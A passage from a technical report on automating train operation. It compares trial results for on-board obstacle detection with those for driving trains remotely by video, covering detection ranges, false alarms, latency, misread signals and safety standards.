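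Japanese accident records give much shorter distances, with medians of 60 metres for fallen trees and 30 metres for rocks. These records understate what drivers can do because they leave out cases where a driver saw the obstacle early and stopped. The experiments probably overstate it because participants expect an obstacle.

The same problem affects the largest new set of measurements. They come from a project that, according to DLR's *ATO-Sense*, uses drivers' performance as a benchmark for the technical system. Forty-three qualified drivers drove simulators at 40, 100 and 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw a cube on or beside the track, which produced 711 reaction times. The cubes were 90 or 180 centimetres wide and either the orange of a German safety jacket or a duller brown. *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* reports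 that size, contrast and speed all had significant effects, while the effect of the train protection system was inconclusive.

The drivers encountered up to eight cubes in about half an hour, far more obstacles than they would at work. The track was also straight, and the published data do not include how many cubes they missed altogether. The results are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a tired driver overlooks a person.

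Railways rarely record the collisions that drivers avoid, but researchers can also estimate their number from accident records. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) assumes that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves, so the accident rate in those conditions equals the rate at which obstacles appear. If obstacles are equally common by day on straight track, any lower accident rate there must be due to the driver.

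In the European region they studied, 41.55 percent of train running took place by day on straight track, but only 33.72 percent of the accidents did. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is then

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) ÷ (66.28 / 58.45) = 0.28

or 28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16 to 40 percent. Across all conditions, the estimate falls to 12 percent.

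The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A slow train can stop for an obstacle at night, which would make the true figure higher. The figure would be lower if animals and trespassers are more common after dark. Track counted as curved if its radius was below 10 kilometres, so even very gentle bends were treated as blind. The data also include stones thrown at trains, which no driver could avoid by braking. Several of the paper's authors work for Futurail, a company developing autonomous trains, which benefits if the human standard looks easy to meet. Still, the low figure fits the stopping distances. By the cautious formula, a driver who sees a person at 240 metres can stop from about 61 km/h, but at 60 metres from only 28 km/h.

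### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera provides colour and detail, which software needs to distinguish a person from a post. Its range depends largely on the lens. Each stereo camera on the NS train that Braakman and colleagues describe spreads 1,216 pixels across a 48-degree view, so a person half a metre wide covers about 15 pixels at 50 metres but only two at 300. The train also carried a zoom camera with 2,064 pixels across 16 degrees, which would put 12 pixels on the same person at 300 metres but has a much narrower view.

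Lidar measures distance directly and emits its own light, so it also works in the dark. In static tests on the NS train, its measurements were accurate to within a metre for objects up to 100 metres away, while the stereo camera's error was up to 10 percent. But the unit's laser beams are 0.13 degrees apart, so the gaps between them widen with distance. Neighbouring points are 20 centimetres apart at 90 metres and nearly 70 centimetres apart at 300, where two beams could pass on either side of a person. Beyond about 90 metres, the software often recognised an object in the zoom picture but had too few lidar points to locate it on the track.

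Radar uses radio waves, which carry further and pass through fog and heavy rain much better than light. It measures distance and speed, but its picture is too coarse to identify most objects. Thermal cameras detect the body heat of people and animals, which is most useful at night. The thermal camera on the NS train had only 320 pixels across a 56-degree view, so a person 50 metres away was about three pixels wide.

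Engineers can combine these sensors at two stages. They can merge the measurements first, as in the NS lidar unit, where software finds a person in the camera picture and then reads the distance from the lidar points there. Alternatively, each sensor can produce its own list of objects, which software then compares. *CLOCs-R* (2026) adds radar to a method that combines camera and lidar detections, because radar is expected to help most at long range. Its data come from roads, with labelled objects up to about 200 metres away. A train can stop within 200 metres only if it is travelling at about 55 km/h or less, so road research can give railways methods but little evidence at the distances fast trains need.

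No combination of sensors on the train solves the problem of curves. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the track 200 metres away lies more than 11 degrees to one side. The NS zoom camera covers only 8 degrees on each side, so it misses that stretch. A wider lens would capture it, but with fewer pixels on each object, and no lens can see through a hillside or a wood. Distance errors are also more serious on curves, because a small error can determine whether the software places an object on the track or beside it.

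Sensors have their best chance of outperforming a driver in the dark, when the driver's range falls to less than 60 metres. The Dutch trial did not test this. CAF's internal tests suggest that cameras should still work at short range under station lighting, and that reflective vests should make people easier to detect.

### Missed obstacles and needless stops

Detection software gives each possible object a score and reacts if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the train detects faint or distant objects sooner but also brakes more often for shadows and bushes. Tagiew therefore argues that railways should measure the distance at which a system has detected a given share of obstacles, together with the number of false alarms per hour at that threshold. Asking only whether a system detects an obstacle is less useful, because almost any system will detect it eventually, though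 possibly not before the train hits it.

False alarms matter because obstacles are rare. If a detector stops a train needlessly once every 1,000 kilometres, a train that runs 500 kilometres a day would make one needless stop every two days. A test crew might accept that, but a fleet of 200 such trains would make 100 needless stops a day.

Real obstacles would be far fewer. The region Lahneche and colleagues studied had 921 accidents in about 25 months, with some 700 train trips a day. If each trip takes an hour and a half, as they assume, that is one accident in roughly 870 hours of running. At an average of 50 km/h, the fleet of 200 trains would run for 2,000 hours a day and meet two or three real obstacles, with about 40 needless stops for each one.

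On many trains, emergency braking continues until the train has stopped, so each of those false alarms can damage the train and hold up those behind it. Tagiew cites a suggestion from the German project KOMPAS that there should be at most one false emergency stop in 10,000 hours. At that rate, the fleet of 200 would have one every five days, but the detector would have to be 500 times better than the one in the example.

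Tagiew calls avoiding false stops the primary goal and early detection the secondary one. Few railways would keep a system that stopped a hundred trains a day without reason, but failing to detect a person does far more harm than a needless stop. Using different thresholds for the horn and the brakes could ease this conflict. The train could warn people early, on weak evidence, and brake only when the evidence is stronger. Tagiew proposes allowing one false horn signal in 100 hours, which would mean 20 a day across the example fleet, and residents near the line might object.

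Adding a second sensor can reduce either missed obstacles or false stops, depending on how the two sensors are combined. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10 percent of obstacles, and their misses are unrelated. If either can trigger the brakes, the pair misses only 1 percent, but the train stops for false alarms from both. If both must detect an obstacle before the train brakes, false stops become much rarer, but the pair misses 19 percent. In practice the misses are partly related, because a bend or a bush can hide an object from both sensors.

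Software can also wait until an object appears in several pictures in a row. This removes brief errors but adds a delay. Waiting for five pictures at ten a second takes half a second, in which a train at 160 km/h travels 22 metres. Waiting does not remove persistent errors, such as the NS system's tendency to place trains from the next track in its own path on curves.

### Oosterhout: 300 metres in a freight yard

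Some of the longest detection distances reported in recent trials for on-board sensors alone come from a freight yard at Oosterhout in the Netherlands. ProRail, the freight operator Lineas and Alstom ran the trial between 2020 and 2022, and ProRail's *Automatic Shunting* (2023) describes the results. The yard has no signals or train protection, so drivers must check for themselves that the track is clear and the points are correctly set. The partners fitted a diesel locomotive with radar and a set of cameras covering distances from half a metre to a kilometre. It ran at up to 30 km/h with a driver on board.

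The team developed the detection system in stages, starting with recordings of dummies and wagons from a single camera. Later it placed people, a wagon and a car at measured distances from the locomotive, and drove towards them at 10, 20 and 30 km/h. The system detected people and cars at about 300 metres and wagons at about 450, but it could recognise a person as a person only within about 250 metres. With radar and cameras combined, the distance error was below 1 percent.

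In the final tests in November 2022, the locomotive stopped by itself for a person, a car and a wagon. On the day of the public demonstration, the system detected objects that people could not see through the thick fog in the yard. A low sun caused more trouble than the fog, and overhanging grass sometimes blocked the sensors' view. The team did not test detection in curves, although earlier recordings had shown that the sensors lost sight of the track on tight ones.

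ProRail reports few false alarms and no missed obstacles of the kinds it tested, as long as they were in view. It puts the probability of a false detection in one phase at less than 0.1 percent but does not say what it counted. If this means 0.1 percent of pictures, taken at ten a second, there could be up to 36 false detections an hour before any filtering. ProRail says that no statistical conclusions can be drawn from the data. In the moving tests, the locomotive typically began its approach about 200 metres from the object, so the longer distances seem to come mainly from tests in which it stood still.

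Even so, 300 metres is more than four times the 66 metres the locomotive would need to stop from 30 km/h. The trial's main difficulty was with the points. Drivers have to look at the blades, which are the moving rails, but the system could read only the indicator flags beside them. It determined the points' position in 95 percent of cases at 120 to 150 metres and in 99 percent at 50 to 70 metres. One failure in a hundred is too many when wrongly set points can derail a train. ProRail concluded that trains should not run driverless in yards without signals and recommended continuing in yards with train protection, where the signalling would check the points.

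The NS train used simpler equipment and had a much shorter range. In static tests by day, its stereo camera consistently detected people up to 50 metres away and trains and buffer stops up to 70 metres away. The lidar unit with its zoom camera added about 20 metres in each case. The system missed no obstacles in its test runs, but the team made only about ten runs with a mannequin on the yard track, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The mannequin was also adult-sized and wore a reflective vest, like a yard worker, and a child in dark clothes would be harder to detect.

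### SMART2: sensors beside and above the line

SMART2, an EU project that ended in 2022, aimed to detect obstacles around curves. It combined sensors on the train with others beside the track and on a drone. All three sent their data to a cloud-based system, which checked it for hazards. The team tested them together on 5 kilometres of track in Serbia, with obstacles that included a fallen tree and a bicycle on a level crossing. According to CORDIS, the combined system detected obstacles more than 2,000 metres away. The on-board part also ran on a freight train in normal service for 120 kilometres from Niš towards the border with North Macedonia.

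With a detection range of 2,000 metres, a train travelling at 160 km/h can stop with 500 metres to spare. But the team placed the trackside and airborne sensors at strategic points on a short test track. To cover a whole line the same way, a railway would have to install equipment at every blind curve or keep drones in the air, and the train would depend on a data link for warnings. CORDIS gives no figures for missed obstacles or false alarms. The method looks most practical at a few dangerous places, such as level crossings just beyond a bend.

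The table shows the highest speed from which a train could stop within each measured range, again assuming a two-second reaction time and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared.

| Observer | Object | Detected at | Could stop from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by day (German tests) | Person | 240 m | 61 km/h |
| Person, at night (German tests) | Person | Under 60 m | Under 28 km/h |
| NS stereo camera, by day | Person | 50 m | 25 km/h |
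| NS lidar unit, by day | Person | 70 m | 31 km/h |
| Oosterhout radar and cameras | Person | About 300 m | 69 km/h |
| Oosterhout radar and cameras | Wagon | About 450 m | 85 km/h |
| SMART2, all sensors | Various | Over 2,000 m | About 185 km/h |

The speeds are those each range would allow, not speeds demonstrated in the trials. The Oosterhout locomotive never ran faster than 30 km/h under automatic control. The NS team's own limit for a 50-metre range was 34 km/h, because it assumed stronger brakes and a shorter reaction time.

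### The Class 430: watching without braking

A detector has to run for a long time on a real line before its false alarm rate is known, and a passive system can do this safely. The AutomatedTrain project's second train, a Class 430 from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, has a passive system. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) describes the train's radar, lidar and cameras, and its test runs with a driver between Esslingen and Kirchheim since early 2026. The train kept its existing authorisation because the conversion did not change the safety-critical systems.

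The article gives no detection distances or error rates. A railway would need about 30,000 hours of running without a false emergency stop to show with 95 percent confidence that a detector makes no more than one in 10,000 hours. One train running ten hours a day would take more than eight years to do this, but a hundred trains could do it in a month. Fitting passive detectors to ordinary trains with drivers would therefore be a sensible step before any railway lets such a system control the brakes.

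### Too few fallen trees

Measuring how often a detector misses obstacles takes even longer than measuring its false alarms. To show that it misses no more than 1 percent of obstacles, a railway needs about 300 encounters without a miss. At the rate of encounters in the region Lahneche and colleagues studied, that would take about 230,000 hours of running, or more than 60 years for a single train. The scarcity of obstacles is also a problem before testing for software that learns from examples, because it needs pictures of obstacles to learn from.

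Road data can only partly substitute for railway data. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that fallen trees and rocks seldom appear in road data, and that obstacle detection is much less developed for railways than for cars. Researchers therefore stage scenes. *RailGoerl24* (2025), for example, is a set of recordings made with amateur actors at a rail test centre in Görlitz. The NS team trained its software on 8,835 pictures from its own tests. This approach suited a trial on one line, but the Oosterhout team warned that teaching a system every new location and type of signal would take a lot of work.

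*Release of the Open-Data-Set* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer source, the R2DATO Open Dataset. The dataset contains eight real scenes from the German and French railways, including crowded platforms, a station at night and raindrops on the lens. It also includes simulated recordings from a digital copy of a Hamburg S-Bahn line, with a van, a trolley, a rock or a stack of pallets on the track. Simulation can produce dangerous scenes safely and label every object exactly.

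The dataset is small, with a few hundred labelled moments from real railways, and its simulated obstacles do not move. The labelled objects in the German scenes include 93 people and 13 trains but no fallen trees or rocks. The dataset mainly contributes by bringing together real scenes and simulated obstacles and offering a first point of comparison for rail software. The German and French parts still differ in structure and labelling method, so the first benchmark covers only the German pictures.

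The early results are poor. Neumaier and colleagues report that a standard detection program trained on everyday photographs scored 0.345 for people and zero for trains, on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training on an earlier set of rail data raised the score for trains to only 0.027 and lowered the score for people to 0.281. The trains in the new pictures looked different from those in the earlier set, so the training did not carry over well. These scores are for a basic program working on single pictures. A complete system would do better, since it can follow an object through many pictures as the train approaches.

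Drivers also look for problems other than obstacles on the track. Tagiew's examples include rails buckled by heat, damaged overhead wires, failed level-crossing barriers and loads slipping on a passing train. A system trained to recognise only people, trains, cars and buffer stops will not report any of these. Neumaier and colleagues suggest that video from automated trains could replace some track inspection, such as spotting pools of water, but detecting cracks in the rails requires other sensors.

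### As good as a driver, or good enough for the line?

No detector will be perfect, so a railway has to decide how well the system must perform. It could require the system to do at least as well as the driver it replaces. European rules allow comparison with an existing system that has proved acceptably safe, and Tagiew and Balaji argue that a driver can serve as that system.

This standard is fair because it does not require a computer to prevent collisions that no driver could prevent. It is easier to apply to some sensors than to others. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that ordinary colour cameras are similar enough to the human eye to be compared with it directly. A system that depends on lidar or radar must show in another way that it is at least as safe, even though it may perform better in fog.

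The main weakness of comparing sensors with drivers is that drivers' performance varies. A detector with a range of 100 metres would be much better than a driver at night and much worse by day, and an average would hide that difference. An average could also hide a shift in risk towards small children, if a system regularly missed them but detected most people earlier than a driver would. Sensors and drivers should therefore be compared separately for day and night, and for each important kind of obstacle.

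The other answer is to start from the hazards on a particular line and work out what the detector must achieve. Rosić, Stamenkovic and colleagues do this in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, using accident statistics and a survey of Serbian drivers to judge which obstacles matter most. The approach suits lines with unusual risks, like Rio Tinto's desert railway, which runs without forward detection between crossings. It also counts a fence or a lower speed limit towards the line's safety.

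But a standard based on hazards can be very strict. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) considers a GoA4 freight train whose detector reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. It sets the tolerable rate for this failure at safety integrity level 3, the second-highest of four, which in railway standards means less than one such failure in 10 million hours. If obstacles appeared as often as in the region Lahneche and colleagues studied, the detector could miss only about one in 13,000, whereas they estimate that drivers fail to avoid nearly nine in ten collisions.

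The two figures measure different things, because seeing a tree too late is not the same as missing it, but they still show how much depends on the choice of standard. ATO-RISK, a German research project, also treats level 3 as the strictest that obstacle detection should need, and accepts a weaker level under some technical and operating conditions. The calculation also needs data on how often obstacles appear on each line, which few railways have. Separately, it is difficult to prove such a low failure rate for software that learns from examples, which complicates approval.

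In a yard, the hazard standard is the better choice. Trains move slowly there, so the railway can require them to stop within sensor range, and Oosterhout suggests that good equipment can detect people far enough ahead. On an open line at 160 km/h, no current on-board system can meet that requirement, and neither can a driver. A reasonable minimum there is that the train matches the driver in each condition. The railway would then use the hazard analysis to find places where that minimum leaves too much risk, such as a busy level crossing. A detector at the crossing can warn the train while it is still more than 1,500 metres away.

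## Can a person drive a train safely by video?

Cameras on a train can send their pictures to a person instead of a computer. A remote driver understands an unexpected scene much better than current software does, but has to work from a flat picture that arrives late and may lack detail. Three recent trials with real trains tested how much these limits matter.

| Trial | Train and route | People driving | Top speed |
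|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2024 | Locomotive without wagons, in a shunting yard | 24 drivers at a remote desk | 30 km/h |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Empty passenger train, on 8 km of main line and in yards | A newcomer to remote driving each test day | 125 km/h |
| Germany (ARTE), 2024 | Diesel train, on 7 to 8 km of public line | 8 drivers and 2 attendants with a tablet on board | 40 km/h |

In all three, a qualified driver stayed on the train and could take over at any time.

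### Twelve tasks in a Zurich yard

*Results of remotely controlled shunting* (Rappo, Wyss and Napoli, 2026) describes the trial that the Swiss railway SBB ran in the Zurich-Mülligen yard in February and March 2024. The drivers were between 20 and 59 years old, with one to 33 years of experience, and most already knew the yard. They sat at a desk in an Alstom office elsewhere in Zurich. Three large screens showed a panorama from cameras behind the windscreen, and a smaller one showed the space just in front of the buffers. Pictures and commands travelled over the public 4G and 5G network, with an average latency of about 500 milliseconds.

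The drivers performed twelve kinds of task, including starting from a signal right beside the front of the locomotive, stopping for a high-visibility vest on a post that stood in for a person, reacting when a signal unexpectedly changed to stop, approaching another vehicle as if to couple, and stopping within a metre of a buffer stop. Most felt ready after one or two training runs of about 30 minutes.

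Drivers did well on almost all the tasks. They succeeded in 91 to 97 percent of attempts at approaching another vehicle, stopping at the buffers, starting from a clearly visible signal and making an uneventful run, but did much worse on two other tasks.

One was spotting a drag shoe, a metal wedge that staff place on a rail to keep parked vehicles from rolling away. A locomotive that runs into a forgotten one can derail. The drivers noticed the shoe in only about a quarter of cases, and staff on the locomotive had to step in for the rest. Among drivers who did both a day and a night session, the rate was 25 percent by day and 17 percent at night. Rappo and colleagues report 24 drivers in this comparison, but their schedule lists only 12 who did both sessions. The difference is therefore probably three drivers against two, too small to show that darkness made the task harder.

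Some drivers saw the vest from as far as 192 metres away, but one didn't see the drag shoe until it was about 9 metres away. With the half-second delay and the cautious braking values used earlier, a locomotive could stop within 9 metres only if it were travelling at about 8 km/h or slower. Rappo and colleagues attribute the misses to the shoe's small size and the poor picture. They recommend that the screen show such objects, and the position of the points, from 100 metres away.

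The other difficult task was working out where the locomotive was. It stood before a set of points where two tracks merge, and the signal that applied to it was behind it, out of view. The driver might see another signal beyond the points but could not be sure which track it was for. Drivers succeeded in only about two-thirds of attempts. A driver in the cab can lean out of the window and read the track number, but the fixed cameras often did not show it.

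Reporting the wrong position is dangerous because the traffic controller may not catch the mistake. The controller checks the reported position against the track diagram and, if a different vehicle is standing there, may confirm it as the remote driver's train. Both then have the train in the wrong place. The online map at the remote driver's desk was too rough to prevent this, and it showed the locomotive's direction only once the locomotive was moving.

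This problem should be easier to solve than the drag shoe, because it does not depend on better cameras. The control centre already has data on which tracks are occupied, so the desk could show the locomotive's exact position and direction on the same diagram. Rappo and colleagues recommend this and a rear-view camera for signals the locomotive has passed.

### Was it really as good at night?

The other results differed little between day and night. All the drivers stopped successfully at the buffers at night, compared with 87 percent by day. But for safety reasons, every driver did the night session second, so practice could have hidden the effect of darkness.

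The drivers reported that darkness made the picture harder to read. Signal lamps merged into a blob, wet sleepers reflected extra spots of light, and it was hard to see which way the points were set. They also drove more slowly in the dark.

Some drivers estimated that they drove the locomotive up to 50 percent slower by video than they would have from the cab. If this persisted, it would remove much of the economic benefit. In the earlier depot example, a remote driver could handle about twice as many 12-minute movements because they no longer had to walk between trains. If each movement took 24 minutes by video, the gain would fall to about 20 percent. This calculation uses the most pessimistic estimate, and experienced remote drivers would probably be faster.

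However, nobody timed the same tasks from the cab. DLR, which studied the drivers for SBB, decided with SBB against a measured comparison because the desk was an early prototype (Dreßler, Brandenburger and colleagues, 2025, *HTO Analysis on Remote Shunting Operations*). That was reasonable for finding design faults, but it leaves the drag-shoe result without a baseline. A driver in the cab would presumably see more of the shoes, but the trial can't show how many more.

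### Two misread signals between Hengelo and Enschede

The Dutch trial tested remote driving at much higher speeds. Between June and September 2025, the train made 92 remotely driven runs, covering about 750 kilometres in 18 hours and 10 minutes. On each test day, that day's driver made three training runs, then four to seven runs for the research.

The video took 150 to 200 milliseconds to reach the desk in Utrecht, less than half the Swiss delay. The engineers measured the delay by filming a reference clock on the train and comparing the time on the screen with the same reference in Utrecht.

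The drivers quickly learned to accelerate, brake and follow the signals, but had trouble judging distance. At Enschede Kennispark, they had to stop at a sign on the platform, and some stops were more than 20 metres off. Braakman and colleagues give the average distance from the sign as 0.3 metres, but they count stops before the sign as positive and stops beyond it as negative, so the two apparently cancel out. The cameras did not cover the area to the front right of the train, so the sign could disappear from the picture before the train reached it.

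The most serious event happened just before a lunch break. The driver had completed several runs, and the test leader had just told them they were doing well. After Kennispark, the train came to a yellow signal, which was unusual on this route. The driver braked slightly, as the train protection system required, but later could not remember consciously noticing the signal. At the next signal, the driver hesitated between yellow and red, decided on yellow and announced it to the crew. By the time the driver realised it was red, the safety driver was already braking harder. The train stopped at a safe distance from the signal.

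Braakman and colleagues blame a combination of tiredness, expectation, unfamiliar equipment and the difficulty of telling red from yellow on the screen. The driver also admitted becoming overconfident after the compliment. Drivers in cabs misread signals for some of the same reasons, but the poor colours came from the video.

The report's summary lists this as the only safety intervention, but its detailed results include a second, when another driver failed to recognise a flashing yellow signal. That signal means the track ahead may be occupied and the train must be able to stop within the visible distance. At two interventions in 92 runs, a railway making 100 such runs a day would need a safety driver to step in about twice a day. All the remote drivers were on their first day at the desk, so experienced ones should do better, but the trial does not show by how much.

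The cameras caused some of the problems. The engineers chose fast-responding models to keep the delay short, but these have small sensors that handle strong contrasts and subtle colour differences less well. At some exposure settings, a steadily lit signal lamp also seemed to switch off from time to time. This matters because a flashing yellow and a steady yellow are different instructions. In Zurich, the screens sometimes showed a red main signal as white.

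In a small side experiment, the remote driver and the safety driver each called out the signals as soon as they were sure of them, without hearing each other. The safety driver called them earlier. Braakman and colleagues do not give the distances, but this is the most direct comparison between desk and cab in any of the three trials.

Better cameras should help. With ETCS, a railway could also send the movement authority to the desk as data, so that the driver no longer has to recognise a coloured lamp. But many depots do not have ETCS.

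Some drivers also felt unwell. Of seven who answered a questionnaire on motion sickness, two had no discomfort, three had some discomfort that may have had other causes, and two had eight to ten mild symptoms. A research leader in the control room was affected too. The runs were short, with breaks, so the effect of a full shift is unknown. Braakman and colleagues had not considered motion sickness when designing the desk, and expect a better design could reduce it.

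### One second to correct the computer

In another set of Dutch tests, the remote driver had less to do. Automatic train operation (ATO) drove the train while a person in Utrecht watched by video (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026, *Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station*).

The line has no ETCS, so a camera system on the train had to read the signals for the ATO. The ATO used high-confidence readings automatically unless the driver objected. For less certain readings, the system prompted the driver to confirm or correct them on a keypad before the train passed the signal. Most readings were correct, but difficult light caused some errors.

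The drivers had too little time to make corrections at full speed. On average, the system read a signal reliably only when it was 30 to 40 metres away, or about one second at 125 km/h. Within that second, the proposed reading had to reach Utrecht and the driver had to compare it with the video. If it was wrong, the driver had to enter the colour, any number shown with it and whether either was flashing, and the correction had to travel back to the train. Drivers managed this only when the train was slower or the system read the signal earlier.

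Braakman and colleagues suggest either sensors that can read signals from further away or a limit of 80 to 100 km/h. The first is more convincing, because even at 80 km/h a train covers 40 metres in 1.8 seconds. A faster network would help little, because most of the time is spent on reading and typing.

The arrangement worked better for ordinary supervision. The drivers could start the ATO, watch it stop at a station and take over by braking. One driver sensibly braked for a red signal because the ATO had not yet started braking. The ATO often braked late, so it may still have stopped in time.

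Only two drivers took part, and both knew the desk and the ATO well. They tried each task at least three times, in daylight and good weather. Both felt safe as long as there was plenty of room for error, but were reluctant to supervise a train running close to its speed limit on slippery rails. One also admitted to being more easily distracted than when driving.

### What the tablet tests compared

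ARTE's tablet had much simpler controls, with two camera views, a speed display and separate levers for power and brakes. *Human Factors evaluation of a tablet-based train remote control* (Naumann and Adam, 2025) reports three rounds of tests with 36 participants in all, the first on a model railway.

The ten people who drove on the public line were all on board. The comparison with a control centre comes from a different group of 13 people on Alstom's test track in Salzgitter. They drove over 1,200 metres at up to 25 km/h, and the control centre was about a kilometre away. ARTE therefore did not test anyone driving at 40 km/h from a distance.

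Participants rated their mental workload on a scale where 100 was ideal and higher figures meant too much to do. On the test track, the averages were 105 in the cab, 103 in the passenger compartment, 104 beside the track and 110 in the control centre. On the public line, they were 84 in the cab and 83 in the passenger compartment, which suggests that the longer drive gave people slightly too little to do.

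Workload was highest and awareness of the situation lowest when people had only the video. The workload figures alone are weak evidence for this, because individual ratings in the control centre typically varied by about 18 points, much more than the averages differed. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with the control centre last, and the video there had long delays and interruptions. A better connection might have removed much of the difference. On the public line, losing the direct view of the track made almost no difference to workload.

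The finding on awareness is more plausible because it agrees with the other trials. Drivers in Zurich lost track of where they were, and Dutch drivers reported trouble judging their position and speed.

Participants in the model railway test pointed out that the last picture can stay on the screen when the connection fails, so a driver could mistake an old picture of an empty track for a live one. The revised tablet therefore showed a running clock for each video, which turned red if the pictures were late.

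### From delay to distance

A delayed picture shows the track as it was a moment ago, and the train has since moved forward by a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay.

| Speed | 0.2 s (typical Dutch delay) | 0.5 s (average Swiss delay) | 1.2 s (Dutch peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.7 m | 4.2 m | 10 m |
| 125 km/h | 6.9 m | 17 m | 42 m |
| 160 km/h | 8.9 m | 22 m | 53 m |

None of the trials ran at 160 km/h, which is included as a typical speed for a faster main line.

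A steady delay adds little to the distance a train needs to stop. At 30 km/h, a half-second delay adds 4.2 metres to the cautious stopping distance of 66 metres. At 125 km/h, a 0.2-second delay adds 7 metres to a stopping distance of more than 500 metres. Drivers can also compensate by slowing down as they approach something. At 3 km/h, a half-second delay adds only about 40 centimetres, which helps explain why the Zurich drivers could stop so close to the buffers.

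Sudden changes in the delay are harder to manage, because the driver has got used to one response and then gets another. Rappo and colleagues recommend keeping the delay at or below 500 milliseconds and as constant as possible. They advise against shortening it further if that would reduce picture quality. Their results support this, since the drivers coped with the delay but missed the drag shoes.

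The Dutch delay occasionally reached 1.2 seconds when the network was busy. The automatic brakes were triggered only by a delay of two seconds. At 125 km/h, the train could therefore travel 42 metres during a 1.2-second delay before the driver saw any change ahead.

These figures also leave out part of the delay. The Dutch measurement covers only the time from camera to screen. Braakman and colleagues give no figure for how long the driver's command takes to travel back and the brakes take to respond. The Swiss report does not state exactly which delay it measured, though its recommended limit applies to the picture. Several of the Zurich drivers wanted a shorter delay for a locomotive pulling wagons, whose brakes take longer to act.

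### When the connection fails

If the connection drops out entirely, the train has to stop without the remote driver. The Swiss locomotive did this in stages:

1. For the first second, it did not yet treat the connection as lost. At 30 km/h, it would cover about 8 metres.
2. After that second, it cut the traction and coasted. An alarm sounded in the cab, and the desk displayed a warning.
3. If the connection came back within three seconds, the alarm stopped and the locomotive responded to the power lever again immediately.
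4. If it did not, the locomotive applied the service brake by lowering the pressure in the brake pipe.

Rappo and colleagues do not make clear whether the three seconds include the first one. If they do, the locomotive would travel 25 metres before braking, and if they don't, 33 metres. Stopping would take about another 50 metres at the cautious braking rate, for a total of 75 to 83 metres. That is within the 100 metres the driver should be able to see clearly, but leaves little to spare.

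Waiting a few seconds before braking keeps the train from stopping every time the signal drops briefly. This is a fair compromise in a yard. At 125 km/h, the same rule would let a train travel 104 to 139 metres before it began to brake. The Dutch two-second rule reduces this to 69 metres.

Neither trial was designed to test a bad connection. The SBB trial had no long interruptions, and Rappo and colleagues recommend that future tests include lost data and sudden delays. The Dutch team learned more, from unplanned failures. On one run, the connection failed for a few seconds and the train braked as intended. During the festival near Enschede, the connection failed repeatedly at the same place, and the team found out why only later.

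Braakman and colleagues propose that the train should monitor its connection and slow down when the quality drops. At 40 km/h, it would travel 22 metres during a two-second loss of connection, instead of 69. This would usefully supplement reserved network capacity, because it would also help when something other than a crowd weakens the connection.

### Driving without feeling the train

A remote driver at a desk can't feel the train accelerate, brake, tilt on a slope or lose grip, as a driver in the cab can. Several Dutch drivers driving remotely reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125, and explained that they usually judge their speed partly by feel. They slowed down once they, their trainer or the safety driver noticed.

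As a simple partial remedy, SBB put the speed in the middle of the main screen, in steps of 0.1 km/h. At low speed, the remote driver can see at once from the last digit whether the locomotive has started to roll, and can get some idea of the slope from how quickly the digit changes. Rappo and colleagues also recommend displaying the gradient and making the lever vibrate when the wheels slip.

Sound would help too, since drivers listen for the hiss of the brakes releasing and the knock of two vehicles meeting. SBB fitted microphones, but the locomotive's warning light interfered with them so badly that the team stopped using the sound.

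The Dutch drivers used their knowledge of the route to make up for some of what they were missing. They compared trackside buildings and objects with what they remembered to work out where they were and when to brake. Participants in ARTE's model railway test also said that remote drivers need to know the route. Needing route knowledge makes it harder for one driver to switch between trains in different towns. A railway would have to train its remote drivers on every yard and line they might serve, or give them much better maps.

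Other sensations are harder to replace, such as the jolt from a cracked rail, which video would barely show. None of the trials tested this. Bogie sensors like those JR East is planning could send a warning to the desk.

### Before the safety driver can leave

The staff on board also helped the remote driver when nothing had gone wrong. In the Netherlands, they prepared the train and told the remote driver how far off each practice stop had been. After the first day, they also took over the dead-man's device, which checks that the driver is still alert. The remote desk had a button for this instead of the usual pedal, and remote drivers kept forgetting to press it, which set off the emergency brake. So even a run without any intervention did not test whether the remote driver could work alone.

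The trials also left out most faults. The Dutch team deliberately excluded broken signals, train failures and emergencies, and SBB's locomotive never pulled a wagon. This was sensible for a first trial, but the results are better evidence about moving working trains around a depot than about recovering broken-down ones, when the driver also has to work out what has gone wrong.

The evidence for driving by video is strongest for yards. At up to 30 km/h, the drivers could control the locomotive well despite half a second of delay, and the main failures have identifiable causes. A railway could display the locomotive's position on the track diagram and use sensors or yard staff to check for drag shoes. Naumann and Dreßler (2025) similarly consider unstaffed trains in general suitable first for shunting and for short trips from a siding to the first station.

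It is less certain that a remote driver can safely make the run to that first station. The Dutch train made such trips at up to 125 km/h, and the controls and network usually worked, but the two misread signals are a strong reason to keep a driver on board for now. A lower speed limit would give the remote driver more time to recognise a signal, but red and yellow would still look similar on the video.

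Further trials could settle some of this fairly cheaply. Europe's Rail's *Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026) describes how to compare a driver's performance of the same task at a desk and in the cab, and how to class the system's performance as normal, low or insufficient. The Swiss and Dutch trials used only parts of this method. Repeating the Zurich tasks at the desk and in the cab with the same drivers, in a random order and with wagons attached, would show how many of the missed drag shoes were due to the video.

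## Can one person watch many trains and respond in time?

In the video trials, each remote driver controlled a single train. Taking staff off trains saves a railway money only if one remote operator can cover many trains, so each train must rarely need help. But when trains need less help, the operator has less to do and finds it harder to stay alert and in practice.

One operator cannot continuously watch many trains, so each train has to detect its own problems, stop and alert the operator. If the operator spent ten seconds on the video from each of 100 trains, checking them all would take 17 minutes, and a train at 80 km/h would travel 22 kilometres between checks. Once a train has stopped itself, a late response shouldn't cause a collision, but the train blocks the line and its passengers are stuck.

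### Two operators for a hundred trains

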